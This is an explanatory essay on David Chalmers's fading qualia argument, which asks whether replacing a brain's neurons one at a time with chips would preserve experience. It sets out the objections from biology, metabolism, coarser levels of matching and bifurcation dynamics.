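# The fading qualia argument and the half-replaced brain

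## The question and the terms it needs

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment about whether a system organized exactly like a conscious brain but made of something else, such as silicon chips, would have experiences, and whether they would be the same as the brain's. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its name and standard form in a 1995 paper and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagines chips replacing a person's neurons one at a time and argues that the person's experience would not change. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls it perhaps the strongest argument for the view that consciousness requires no particular material, then tries to show how an opponent can resist it.

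A system is conscious, or has experiences, if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and "experience" and "consciousness" are interchangeable in this debate. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato in good light can tell it from green ones, reach for it and call it red. The tomato also looks bright and saturated to that person, and it looks duller as evening comes on. Philosophers call such felt qualities of experience *qualia*. The way a headache hurts is another example. Vividness also counts among the qualia, and the fading qualia argument concerns a supposed loss of vividness that makes no difference to what anyone says or does.

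### Functional organization

The brain and its silicon counterpart share a functional organization, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a functional organization by listing abstract components, the number of possible states for each, and the rules of dependence. These rules define how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. The specification leaves open what the components are made of.

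A very small case shows how this works. Take two components, A and B, each of which can be in state 0 or state 1. At every tick of a clock, A moves to the state B was in, and B moves to the opposite of the state A was in:

A(t+1) = B(t)
B(t+1) = 1 − A(t)

A and B both start at 0. At each tick, A copies B's previous value, and B takes the opposite of A's previous value. The pair (A,B) therefore goes from (0,0) to (0,1), then (1,1), then (1,0), and back to (0,0), after which the cycle repeats.

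An engineer could build this out of two relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Two people with flags could also do it. At each beat of a drum, Ana puts her flag in the position Ben's was in on the previous beat, and Ben puts his in the position opposite to the one Ana's was in.

| State (A, B) | Relays | Flags | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | both open | both down | (0,1) |
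| (0,1) | A open, B closed | Ana's down, Ben's up | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | both closed | both up | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | A closed, B open | Ana's up, Ben's down | (0,0) |

Both the relays and the flag-wavers *realize* the organization. In each case one can match physical parts to A and B, and their positions to 0 and 1, so that the physical causes and effects follow the two rules.

Two systems can go through the same sequence of states without sharing the same organization. Suppose a timer switches two lamps on and off in the order dark-dark, dark-lit, lit-lit, lit-dark. The lamps go through the same cycle as the flags, but neither lamp's state depends on the other's. If someone unscrews the second lamp, the first carries on as before. But if someone holds Ben's flag down, Ana's will stay down too from the next beat on. The rules cover what each part would do even in circumstances that may never come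 up, so a silicon brain that shared a person's organization would have to match the person in those circumstances as well.

Any physical system has many functional organizations, because we can divide it into parts coarsely or finely. If we treat Ana and Ben as a single component with four states, their organization is just a cycle of four states, which a traffic light with four phases also has. Brains have simple organizations too. Chalmers thinks that the two hemispheres, with a suitable choice of states, probably realize an organization with only two components. We wouldn't expect every system with that two-component organization to share the brain's experiences.

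Chalmers therefore requires a match at a fine enough grain, meaning a level of detail that determines how the system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances. For the brain he uses the level of single neurons, though he allows that a coarser level might be enough. Two systems can behave alike without having the same organization. A machine that looked up every response in an enormous table could imitate a person perfectly, even though its parts depended on one another in quite different ways.

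The two systems must also be in corresponding states when they are compared. The same rules govern the relays and the flags, but if the relays are at (0,1) while the flags are at (1,1), the two pairs are at different points in the cycle. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, whose brain might share his organization in a loose sense but who does not share his experiences. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states.

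Chalmers uses that term to state the thesis he defends, the principle of *organizational invariance*, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to that system's. As Mogensen points out, the principle is conditional. It allows that a human brain may have no isomorphs except other brains, because it may turn out that only neurons and their supporting cells can do what neurons do. In that case the principle would be true but would have no implications for silicon.

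### Absent and inverted qualia

One can reject organizational invariance in two ways. The first is to hold that a functional isomorph of a conscious being might have no experience at all, a possibility called *absent qualia*. The second is to hold that the isomorph might have experiences that differ from the original's, which is called *inverted qualia*. Such an isomorph would sort tomatoes just as its human counterpart does and call the same ones red, but they would look to it the way blueberries look to the human. The fading qualia argument addresses only absent qualia. Chalmers has a companion argument against inverted qualia, in which a switch swaps a neural circuit for a chip and back.

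The case for absent qualia usually rests on an outlandish example. In *The China Brain*, an extract from "Troubles with Functionalism", Block (1978) imagines a billion people in China, each with a two-way radio, doing the work of a brain for an hour while connected to an artificial body. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) describes a man who works the valves of a system of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, so the system produces correct answers in Chinese. These examples raise the question of whether there could be anything it is like to be the crowd or the water pipes.

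Searle concluded from his example that neither the man nor the pipes *understand* Chinese, although Chalmers cites it as a case against consciousness. Searle allowed that a different chemistry might produce consciousness, and called the matter an empirical question. But he denied that the formal pattern of a brain's activity is ever enough. He thought a thing needs the same causal powers as a brain, and that copying the pattern does not copy those powers.

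Block claimed only that the example raises a *prima facie* doubt about whether the system has experience, one that stands until somebody answers it. Chalmers replies that brains raise the same doubt, since nobody who didn't already know would guess that a lump of gray tissue could feel anything. He concludes that intuition is a poor guide to which physical systems have experience. Block had anticipated this reply. He argued that we have an overwhelming reason to set aside the doubt about brains, because we know that we have both brains and qualia, but no such reason in the case of the crowd. He considered the artificial body's winces weak evidence of experience, because the best explanation of them is that somebody designed the system to wince as people do.

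Block seems right that the two doubts are not equally strong. Still, an unanswered doubt about the crowd is not evidence that the crowd feels nothing, and Block acknowledged that an independent reason to credit it with a mind would defeat his argument. Chalmers, who describes the debate as a stand-off between opposing intuitions, tries to supply such a reason. He starts with the cases that lie between an ordinary person and the outlandish systems.

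### What kind of impossibility is at stake

Chalmers argues only that absent qualia are naturally impossible, not that they are logically impossible. Something is *logically* possible if its description involves no contradiction, and *naturally* possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. Some philosophers write "nomologically" or "empirically" possible instead of "naturally" possible. A stone that falls upward when gravity alone is acting on it is logically possible but naturally impossible.

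The distinction removes an apparent inconsistency in Chalmers's views. Outside this debate, he is best known for claiming that zombies, creatures physically identical to humans but without experience, are logically possible. That claim seems to conflict with his denial that a silicon isomorph might lack experience.

His answer depends on what he takes zombies to show. If the physical facts do not guarantee experience by logic alone, then something else connects the two in our world, and Chalmers thinks it is a set of laws. A world of zombies would be a world in which those laws did not hold. That leaves open what the laws are. Here are two candidates, with F standing for the fine-grained organization of some person's brain and E for that person's experience:

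1. Whatever has organization F has experience E.
2. Whatever has organization F *and consists of living neurons* has experience E.

Both laws give the person experience E. Both also rule out zombies in the actual world, since a zombie has the neurons as well as the organization. They differ only about an isomorph made of something else. Organizational invariance requires a law of the first kind. The second belongs to a *biological theory of consciousness*, on which experience needs living or neural material in addition to the right organization. We cannot decide between the laws by logic alone. An unconscious silicon isomorph is conceivable, but that is not evidence for the biological theory. Chalmers points out that we can likewise make sense of a world in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false, and this does not refute the theory.

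Chalmers therefore calls his conclusion *nonreductive functionalism*. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system's states relate causally to one another, to its inputs and to its behavior. In the strongest versions, an experience *is* a functional state, so an isomorph without it is impossible in every sense. Chalmers claims only that organization is sufficient for experience given the laws of nature. This leaves open whether experience is anything more than organization. The view is compatible with property dualism, which treats experience as a further feature of the world that laws tie to physical systems, and with some forms of physicalism. Readers who find zombies incoherent can therefore accept the argument as easily as Chalmers can.

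He gives two reasons why the argument cannot establish the stronger conclusion. He thinks a system whose experience has faded without its noticing is very implausible but still intelligible, and an argument from implausibility cannot establish a logical impossibility. The argument also starts from the fact that certain biological systems are conscious. We know this from our own case, and it is not a logical truth, so no conclusion that depends on it is one either. The weaker conclusion is still significant. Nir Aides, who criticizes the argument in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, says it is meant to show that consciousness could be irreducible and a conscious computer still possible.

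### Before Chalmers

The idea of replacing neurons one by one was at least fifteen years old when Chalmers took it up, and it began in an argument about meaning. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary published alongside Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) asked what would happen if chips gradually replaced your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He suggested that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep talking just as you do now but at some point stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn thought this an astonishing thing to believe and offered it as a reason to doubt Searle, but he did not ask whether your experience of color would fade during the replacement.

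Other versions followed. Steven Savitt's "Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply" (1982) took up the same dispute with Searle. Tom Cuda's "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985) argued against the idea that neurons have some special ability to support a mind. By 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had a version called the "brain prosthesis", which *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) presents as a question about how subjective experience would change as synthetic neurons replaced the original ones. Searle considered gradual replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one outcome he imagined, the patient loses conscious vision while his voice continues to report what is in front of him.

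Chalmers cites Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle and calls the scenario relatively familiar, but he thinks it needs more careful analysis. Pylyshyn had looked mainly at the end of the process, when the speaker would no longer mean anything. Chalmers focuses on the middle of the series, on a system that still has some experience and is, by the definition of an isomorph, disposed to describe its experience exactly as the original person would.

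## Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's series runs from an ordinary person, whom Mogensen calls Dave, to Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave with silicon chips in place of neurons. Dave is at a basketball game. Fans are shouting around him, his head throbs, and the players' uniforms look bright red and yellow to him. Robot is watching the same game and makes the same remarks about it. The systems between them have progressively more chips and fewer neurons, and each differs only slightly from its neighbors.

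A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. If these signals raise its voltage far enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to the neuron's far ends and makes them release chemicals called neurotransmitters onto the next cells. Chalmers first imagines replacing one neuron with a chip. Devices called transducers convert the electrical signals and ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result into electrical and chemical outputs. The neighboring cells receive exactly what the original neuron would have sent them.

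Next, Chalmers replaces a neighboring neuron too. The two chips can communicate without chemistry, so he replaces the transducers between them with an ordinary digital connection. Suppose that five neurons, A to E, stand in a row and each signals to the next. Replacing C requires two conversions, one where B's signal comes in and one where C's signal goes out to D. Replacing D as well leaves the number at two, because the conversion between C and D disappears and a new one appears between D and E. Real neurons have thousands of connections, so the border of a silicon region would be far more tangled, but as the region grows, there is still biochemistry only at its edges. In the last case, no neurons remain, and transducers connect the silicon to a body's eyes, ears and muscles. That system is essentially a copy of Robot.

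Only the material changes across the series, while the functional organization stays the same, and so does everything the system does or would do. Each system shouts when Dave would shout, complains about its headache and admires the uniforms. Strictly, the organization stays the same only at the level of whole neurons. From the second replacement on, the chemical gap between two cells is gone, so anything else in the brain that was responding to the chemicals in that gap has lost its input. Chalmers addresses this problem for glial cells, which support and surround the neurons. If glial cells play a real part in the processing, he counts them as components of the organization and replaces them with chips too.

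### The argument in steps

The argument is a *reductio*: Chalmers assumes what he wants to refute and draws out its consequences.

1. Suppose that a system like Robot is naturally possible and has no experience.
2. Then a series of systems leading from Dave to Robot is naturally possible too. Each differs only slightly from the one before, and all of them share Dave's functional organization.
3. Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
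4. It is implausible that experience vanishes suddenly, because replacing a single neuron would then put an end to a whole field of vivid experience.
5. It is implausible that experience fades, because a system in the middle, which Chalmers calls Joe, would then be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it was experiencing.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is implausible. If a system like Robot is naturally possible, it probably has experience.

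The word in steps 4 and 5 is "implausible", not "impossible", so the conclusion can only be that Robot *probably* has experience. Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument and says it isn't a proof. He doesn't think proof is available in this area, where one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being in the world. An opponent can still believe in absent qualia, but Chalmers thinks the belief is harder to defend than it seemed. He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which quantum mechanics seems to leave neither alive nor dead. The cat example doesn't show which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, but every interpretation has to address it.

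Chalmers uses no numbers, but one can turn his steps into a rough limit on how confident an opponent may be. Let A be the supposition in step 1. If A is true, then either experience would vanish suddenly along the series (S), or it would fade (F), or there is no such series, even though Robot is possible (N). Therefore:

P(A) ≤ P(S) + P(F) + P(N)

Someone who gives S and F a probability of 5 percent each, and is certain that the series is possible, can give absent qualia in silicon a probability of at most 10 percent. If the same person thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the series is impossible, the limit rises to 50 percent. The formula leaves out the possibility that Robot itself is impossible. In that case A would be false, but this would not show whether silicon can feel.

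### What a neuron does besides fire

Engineers can already imitate part of what neurons do. MIT Technology Review's *A silicon chip that mimics the brain's neurons could help fight paralysis* describes chips modeled on two kinds of rat neuron, one involved in breathing and one from the hippocampus. The chips use a billionth of the power of a standard microprocessor. In November 2025 Loughborough University announced an artificial "transneuron". Its pulse rate changes with its inputs, and it responds differently to two signals depending on whether they arrive together or out of step.

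These devices reproduce patterns of firing. A replacement for one of Dave's neurons would also have to reproduce everything else the neuron does that affects the rest of his brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that the parts of the brain do so many jobs at once, in such entangled ways, that very few materials could do them all.

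One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain. An ordinary neurotransmitter arrives at a synapse, where a transducer could detect it, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and can arrive anywhere. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes up the example and says that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Chips at the edges of a silicon region would have to sense real nitric oxide, while those deeper inside would have to calculate how it would have spread.

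The neuron may not be the right unit to replace. Cao points out that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can fire their own spikes and release neurotransmitter locally, with hardly any effect on the cell body. A chip that reproduced only the neuron's main output would miss this activity. Chalmers could reply that we can replace a neuron piece by piece, and he does consider replacements smaller than a cell. Glial cells also do more than support neurons. Cao cites work on fruit flies showing that astrocytes, one type of glial cell, directly control some behaviors, including the startle response. These findings add to what must be replaced, but they don't show that any of it is irreplaceable.

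The chemistry that keeps cells alive presents a more general problem. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains that at the scale of nanometers, or millionths of a millimeter, water molecules strike each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second. The cell works by biasing this random motion in useful directions. Such living systems keep changing how they respond as a result of their own activity. Engineers design computers to avoid that sort of drift, except where they program it in. So as chips replace neurons, Godfrey-Smith argues, the system will work more and more differently on the inside and must also behave more and more differently. He does not claim that silicon that did the same things as neurons would fail to feel because it was silicon.

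Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith's attempt to link metabolism to experience fails, largely because of the nature and modularity of metabolism. If metabolism is modular, an engineer might be able to copy only the modules that affect signaling.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth gives an example in which upkeep and signaling seem hard to separate. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire spikes to clear waste products of their metabolism. Seth concludes that a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism, which silicon is not suited to have. This conclusion seems too quick, because a chip could keep a running estimate of how much waste the old neuron would have built up and fire when it got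 high enough. The other neurons would receive the same spikes at the same times. Functional organization, as Chalmers defines it, requires some state that plays the role of the waste level, and a number in the chip's memory can play that role. Still, the chip's designers would have to model a good part of the neuron's chemistry as well as its synapses.

Cao attributes this entanglement to evolution, which over time made the brain's workings depend on many accidental features of its parts. Something similar can happen in silicon. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used a search procedure modeled on evolution to configure chips with rewirable circuits. Some of the resulting designs depended on where components sat in relation to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to get around this by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.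 A copy of such a chip based only on its wiring diagram might well not have worked. But an engineer could presumably have designed an ordinary circuit to do the same job in a different way.

Speed and space may be the hardest obstacles, because Dave's chips have to respond as fast as neurons and fit inside his head. Cao notes that simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, a 2022 paper, adds that unavoidable tradeoffs between energy and information count against the idea that the material of a mind doesn't matter. But a chip might not have to simulate individual proteins. It would need to reproduce their combined effect on the rest of the brain, and nobody knows how much molecular detail that takes.

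In his 2025 paper, Seth says that considerations like these do not rule out a conscious silicon system, but do challenge the assumption that there must be one. In his 2026 essay he goes further and says that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle" because a perfect silicon equivalent of any part of the brain is impossible. The earlier conclusion fits the evidence better, because the examples show that replacing a neuron would be much harder than Chalmers's description suggests, but don't include an effect of one neuron on another that no chip could ever produce.

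### If no chip could do it

Chalmers answered objections of this sort in 1995. He says that prosthetic arms and legs already exist, and he sees no reason in principle why prosthetic neurons couldn't. Even if a technical problem prevented the replacement, such as a lack of room for the chips, he thinks this would have no bearing on the principle of organizational invariance. He argues that gradual replacement would surely be possible between other pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to hold that organization determines experience only in those systems.

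This reply works best in a case Mogensen mentions but sets aside, where a silicon isomorph of the whole brain is possible but can't be reached by replacing single neurons. It is less convincing against Cao, who argues that the laws of nature limit how much computation fits into a given space and time, and that this may put some simulations permanently out of reach. Better engineering can solve some shortages of room, but not those imposed by physics.

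Chalmers replies that his principle is conditional, so it doesn't apply to silicon if silicon cannot do what neurons do, perhaps because no computer can compute it. He gives the same kind of answer to Searle, who suggested that a patient whose neurons were being replaced might slowly become paralyzed. Chalmers says such patients would no longer have the original organization, so the principle wouldn't apply to them either. Cao accepts this reasoning. She says her case is compatible with organizational invariance because she disputes only whether different materials can share the brain's organization.

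The reply preserves the principle, but the principle now rules out much less. If only living neurons can have the brain's organization, then a law that requires both that organization and living neurons makes the same predictions as Chalmers's law for every naturally possible system. A biological theorist can therefore accept organizational invariance and still hold that consciousness requires living neurons.

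The thought experiment would also lose its value as evidence. Seth objects that we can't learn much about our world by imagining situations that we have good reason to think its laws forbid. Chalmers can't easily disagree, since he says that the mere fact that absent qualia are intelligible has no bearing on whether they are naturally possible.

Robot doesn't have to be made of silicon, though. *Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020) discusses Brownian computers, which compute using the random motion of molecules. The paper argues that they resemble metabolism in scale, surroundings and randomness, and that they meet Godfrey-Smith's criteria. If an isomorph of Dave could be such a machine, the fading qualia argument would apply to it. Godfrey-Smith might not object, since he doesn't think the particular chemical elements have to matter. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's paper,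 cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and calls it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of.

Block disagrees with Chalmers more directly. In a 2019 reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, he mentioned some ways neurons affect one another that might be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. For instance, neurotransmitters spread slowly through the fluid outside cells, and many kinds of molecules pass between neurons through direct connections called gap junctions. But he set these problems aside and assumed that the replacement was possible. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, quotes the passage and reports Block's main complaint, that the argument begs the question. Block says that even if the new hardware made no difference to behavior, this would not show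 that experience stayed the same.

Block's "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2026) develops the positive side of this view. According to a blog post about the paper, *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block distinguishes the causal roles that make up a computation from the mechanisms that fill those roles, which he calls realizers. In the example of the two flag-wavers, "copy what B did on the last beat" is a role, and Ana's arm is its realizer. Block thinks theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that experience requires the brain's biological realizers. He admits that someone could describe the realizers as computations too, but he argues that anyone who keeps looking for realizers at lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational.

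Block thinks the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signals in a nervous system might matter. In Chalmers's series, this alternation stops inside the silicon regions as soon as two chips are directly connected. Godfrey-Smith suggests that animals may have it for a practical reason. A purely chemical brain would be slow, and a purely electrical one might be fast but have trouble rewiring itself through experience. He doesn't yet see why the alternation should help explain conscious experience.

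Cao's objection works only if chips fail to do what neurons do. Block's is meant to work even if they don't fail, so the argument is aimed at opponents like him. Block's charge of begging the question is fair against anyone who infers directly from Robot's behavior that Robot has experience. Chalmers instead relies on step 5, the claim that Joe's mistakes would be implausible. Whether Chalmers begs the question depends on whether he can defend that claim without assuming that organization is all that matters.

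### A looser match

Chalmers allows that a match at a coarser level than the single neuron might be enough. Such a match would help with much of the chemistry, since a chip would no longer have to match details that make no difference at that level. Godfrey-Smith doubts that an exact match makes sense at any level. He thinks there is no good answer to whether a duplicate is still perfect if something in it takes a millisecond longer, or if two parallel processes are slightly out of step, because functional similarity comes in degrees. Chalmers asks for a match fine enough to determine behavior, but the behavior of two systems can also be the same at one level of detail and different at another.

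Chalmers replied to this in *The Conscious Mind*, and he raised the passage again when Godfrey-Smith gave his 2023 talk. He argued that a close approximation is good enough because brains are noisy. Suppose a neuron usually fires 10 milliseconds after a certain stimulus, but noise varies the delay between 8 and 12 milliseconds. A chip that fires after 11 milliseconds has done something the neuron might have done itself.

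Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise is part of how living systems work, and that neurons keep changing through use, so small differences will build up. He has a point, because a chip that always fired after 11.9 milliseconds would stay inside the band and still be a poor copy. The chip has to match the whole spread of the neuron's responses and the way they change with use. Engineers can build both noise and learning into a chip, but they would have to get both nearly right for the copy to stay accurate.

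The argument may not need this much accuracy. Suppose that Joe answers questions a few milliseconds late and that his hands are a little less steady than Dave's. If his experience has faded but he still says the uniforms are bright red, and still thinks about them as Dave does, he is just as wrong as before. To remove the difficulty in step 5, the differences would have to affect Joe's judgments about his own experience. If Joe noticed the colors getting dimmer and said so, that would be no problem for a biological theory. Godfrey-Smith expects the differences to add up, "First a little, then a lot", and thinks they could include fading, but he doesn't show that Joe would notice it. He also grants that his point about degrees of similarity doesn't show that biological details matter.

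An approximate version of the argument could show only that Robot probably has experiences broadly like Dave's, not that their experiences are identical.

How coarse could the match be? Seth discusses a way of measuring whether events at one level of description depend on details below it. Let M be a coarse description of the brain, such as which neurons are firing, and let X be its complete physical state. The coarse level is *informationally closed* if, once we know M now, knowing X as well doesn't help us predict M at the next moment:

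P(M(t+1) | M(t), X(t)) = P(M(t+1) | M(t))

The flags meet this condition as long as Ana and Ben follow the rules. If Ana's arm gets tired and sometimes drops by itself, the flags no longer meet it, because the state of her muscles now helps predict where her flag will be. Engineers design conventional computers to meet the condition, so programmers can ignore the electronics. Seth warns that brains may meet it only partly or not at all, but he thinks such measures could help settle the matter by experiment. If some level above the chemistry met the condition, a silicon system could follow the same pattern of changes at that level without copying everything underneath.

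There are reasons to hope for such a level. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that nervous systems keep their functions stable while their molecules constantly change. Chirimuuta infers that the patterns that matter will appear at an intermediate level, as the spiral of a tornado does. Cao doubts that different materials could share these patterns across a whole mind, though she is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions.

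In a 2026 blog post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers an even coarser match, in abilities such as long-term memory or picking out the edges of objects. He thinks it's speculative to claim that computers could never match a frog in this way. Someone who accepts that they could, but denies that the result would be conscious, has to deny that consciousness plays an important role in psychology. He doesn't rule this out, but puts the burden of proof on those who assert it.

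The match must still be fine enough to preserve the processes by which Dave reasons and judges what he is experiencing. A single component that replaced his whole brain and gave the right output for every input might be nothing more than an enormous lookup table. Larger replacements would also weaken step 4. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end Dave's vivid experience of the game. If the smallest part that a chip can replace is a large region of the visual cortex, it is much easier to believe that his experience of color disappears in a single step.

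## Whether experience could vanish at a single step

Dave's experience might stay vivid through the first forty billion replacements and vanish completely at the next one. Chalmers admits that nobody can disprove this, but he thinks it very unlikely. If it happened, a surgeon could make Dave's whole field of experience, including the colors, the noise and the headache, disappear and return by switching between one neuron and its chip. The critical point would also be arbitrary, since there is no reason for it to fall at 50 percent neural rather than 25 percent. And if the surgeon replaced the critical neuron a little at a time, exchanging a few molecules would be enough to end Dave's vivid experience of the basketball game. Chalmers says this would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any we find elsewhere.

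Chalmers objects to a jump from *vivid* experience to none. As Mogensen observes, Chalmers seems to allow that one neuron might make the difference between very faint experience and no experience. But he applies the same reasoning to detail as to brightness. Dave sees many shades of red in the crowd. If all those distinctions survived up to some replacement and then vanished together, Chalmers would count that as another sudden disappearance.

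The complaint about arbitrariness seems the weakest of these. Water's boiling point of 100 degrees Celsius at sea level looks arbitrary until one knows how water molecules attract one another, and a critical proportion of neurons might have an explanation too. But a biological theory could not base that explanation on anything neurons do for the rest of the brain, because the chips do all of that as well.

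### Blinking on demand

The blinking seems bizarre partly because Dave would never notice it. Mogensen answers that ordinary experience may already consist of separate frames with gaps between them, and that we should expect such gaps to go unnoticed because nobody is "there" to register them. According to The Brains Blog's *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* (2015), the psychologist William James similarly thought that gaps we aren't aware of don't feel like interruptions.

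Mogensen cites two reviews of the evidence. VanRullen (2016), in *Perceptual Cycles*, distinguishes rhythmic perception, in which the brain's electrical rhythms make us alternately better and worse at perceiving, from discrete perception, in which they divide experience into frames. His laboratory had run ten experiments that showed people the same stimulus many times while recording their brain waves. What people perceived depended partly on where the wave was in its cycle just before the stimulus appeared, most clearly for rhythms of about 7 and 11 cycles per second. VanRullen concludes that vision may well be discrete. But across the studies he reviews, the wave's position accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of the variation from trial to trial, though measurement noise may hide a larger effect. He also finds several rhythms running at once, with no single rhythm governing all of experience,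 so a low point in one need not interrupt experience as a whole.

The other review, *All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020), covers cases where a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one, and concludes that long stretches of continuous unconscious processing precede each conscious percept. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026) added recordings of brain activity. Participants watched a stream of vertical lines, two of which had a small break, with the lower half shifted left in one line and right in the other. People could not report the two shifts separately, yet the recordings carried information about when the second one occurred. One pattern of activity, at the back of the head, appeared about 200 milliseconds after the first shifted line. A second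 pattern, which the researchers link to the conscious percept, came between about 400 and 600 milliseconds after the stream began. In his review of the 2020 paper for *Inference* (2022), VanRullen accepts that perception updates in discrete steps but argues for about ten percepts a second rather than two.

However, frames need not have gaps between them. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, compare a percept to the display of a digital watch, which shows 23:07 until it changes to 23:08. They also consider that a percept might last only a moment, with nothing following until the next one, and they say that experiments cannot determine which is right. It is also disputed whether perception comes in frames at all. *Subliminal visual stimulation produces behavioural oscillations in multiple frequencies* reports performance that rises and falls rhythmically, but its data can't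 distinguish a discrete process from a continuous one with a rhythmic boost.

If there are gaps between frames of experience, then unnoticed blinking is ordinary, and Chalmers can't call it bizarre just because it goes unnoticed. But such a gap would last a fraction of a second and would accompany a change in brain activity. The surgeon could leave her chip in place for the whole second half of the game. Dave would afterwards remember having watched it, and no process in his brain would have gone differently. Frames also don't help to explain why the material of one neuron should decide whether there is any experience.

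### Steep curves and real jumps

Small causes often have large effects, and Chalmers considers whether this offers a way out. In a nonlinear system, where effects are not proportional to causes, one quantity may depend very sensitively on another. He replies in a footnote that the dependence is still continuous. Take this curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000x))

As x rises from −0.005 to 0.005, y climbs from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, but it passes through every value in between and is exactly 50 percent at x = 0. If y were the vividness of experience and x measured how much of the brain was still neural, some system would have experiences half as vivid as Dave's. Chalmers concludes that the analogy leads back to fading qualia. He adds that sensitive dependence usually comes from many gradual dependencies acting together, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity".

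The series replaces one whole neuron at a time. If the law is steep enough, experience could go from fully vivid to absent within a single replacement, and no system in the series would be half as vivid, even though the law is continuous. The surgeon can create such a system by replacing the critical neuron in pieces and stopping partway. But she can't divide the neuron forever. If the law were so steep that experience vanished with the replacement of one molecule, she couldn't stop partway, and Chalmers's only objection to such a law is that it's very hard to believe.

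### Falling off a cliff

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, think that Chalmers has looked at the wrong feature of nonlinear systems. Such a system usually changes for a short time and then spends most of its time near a stable fixed point, a state it returns to after a small disturbance. Even if the system's moment-to-moment behavior depends continuously on its parts, its stable fixed points can change abruptly, which is called a *bifurcation*. *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics* (2018) describes bifurcations in models of the brain, where slightly strengthening the connections between neurons can make a network's current state unstable or abolish it, and the network suddenly jumps to a very different pattern of activity.

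The example that Sebastián and Martínez use has two quantities. H is the vividness of a person's experience, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Vividness changes over time at the rate

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The system rests where this rate is zero. Taking out a factor of H gives

dH/dt = H(L + H² − H⁴)

so either H = 0 or H⁴ − H² − L = 0. The second equation is a quadratic in H², with the solutions

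H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

At L = −0.24 the square root is 0.2, so H² is 0.6 or 0.4, and H is about 0.77 or 0.63. If H starts at 0.7, the rate is positive and vividness climbs to 0.77. If H starts at 0.6, the rate is negative and vividness falls to zero. So 0.77 is a stable vivid state, zero is a stable dark state, and 0.63 is the tipping point between them.

| L | Stable vivid state | Tipping point | Is H = 0 stable? |
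|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | yes |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 | yes |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 | yes |
| −0.25 | about to vanish, at 0.71 | 0.71 | yes |
| −0.26 | none | none | yes |

As L falls, the vivid state and the tipping point approach each other, and they meet at L = −0.25, where the number under the square root reaches zero. Below that, the square root has no real value and the only resting point left is H = 0. Any drop in L below −0.25, however small, therefore moves the resting level of vividness from 0.71 to zero.

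This is a good answer to Chalmers's footnote as he wrote it. Every term in the equation is continuous, yet no value of L gives a stable state with a vividness between 0 and 0.71. Refining the replacement wouldn't help the surgeon, because she can't make a system settle at 0.4 however finely she adjusts L. Continuous laws can therefore produce a discontinuity, at least in the states where a system comes to rest, so a sudden loss of experience need not involve a jump in the fundamental laws.

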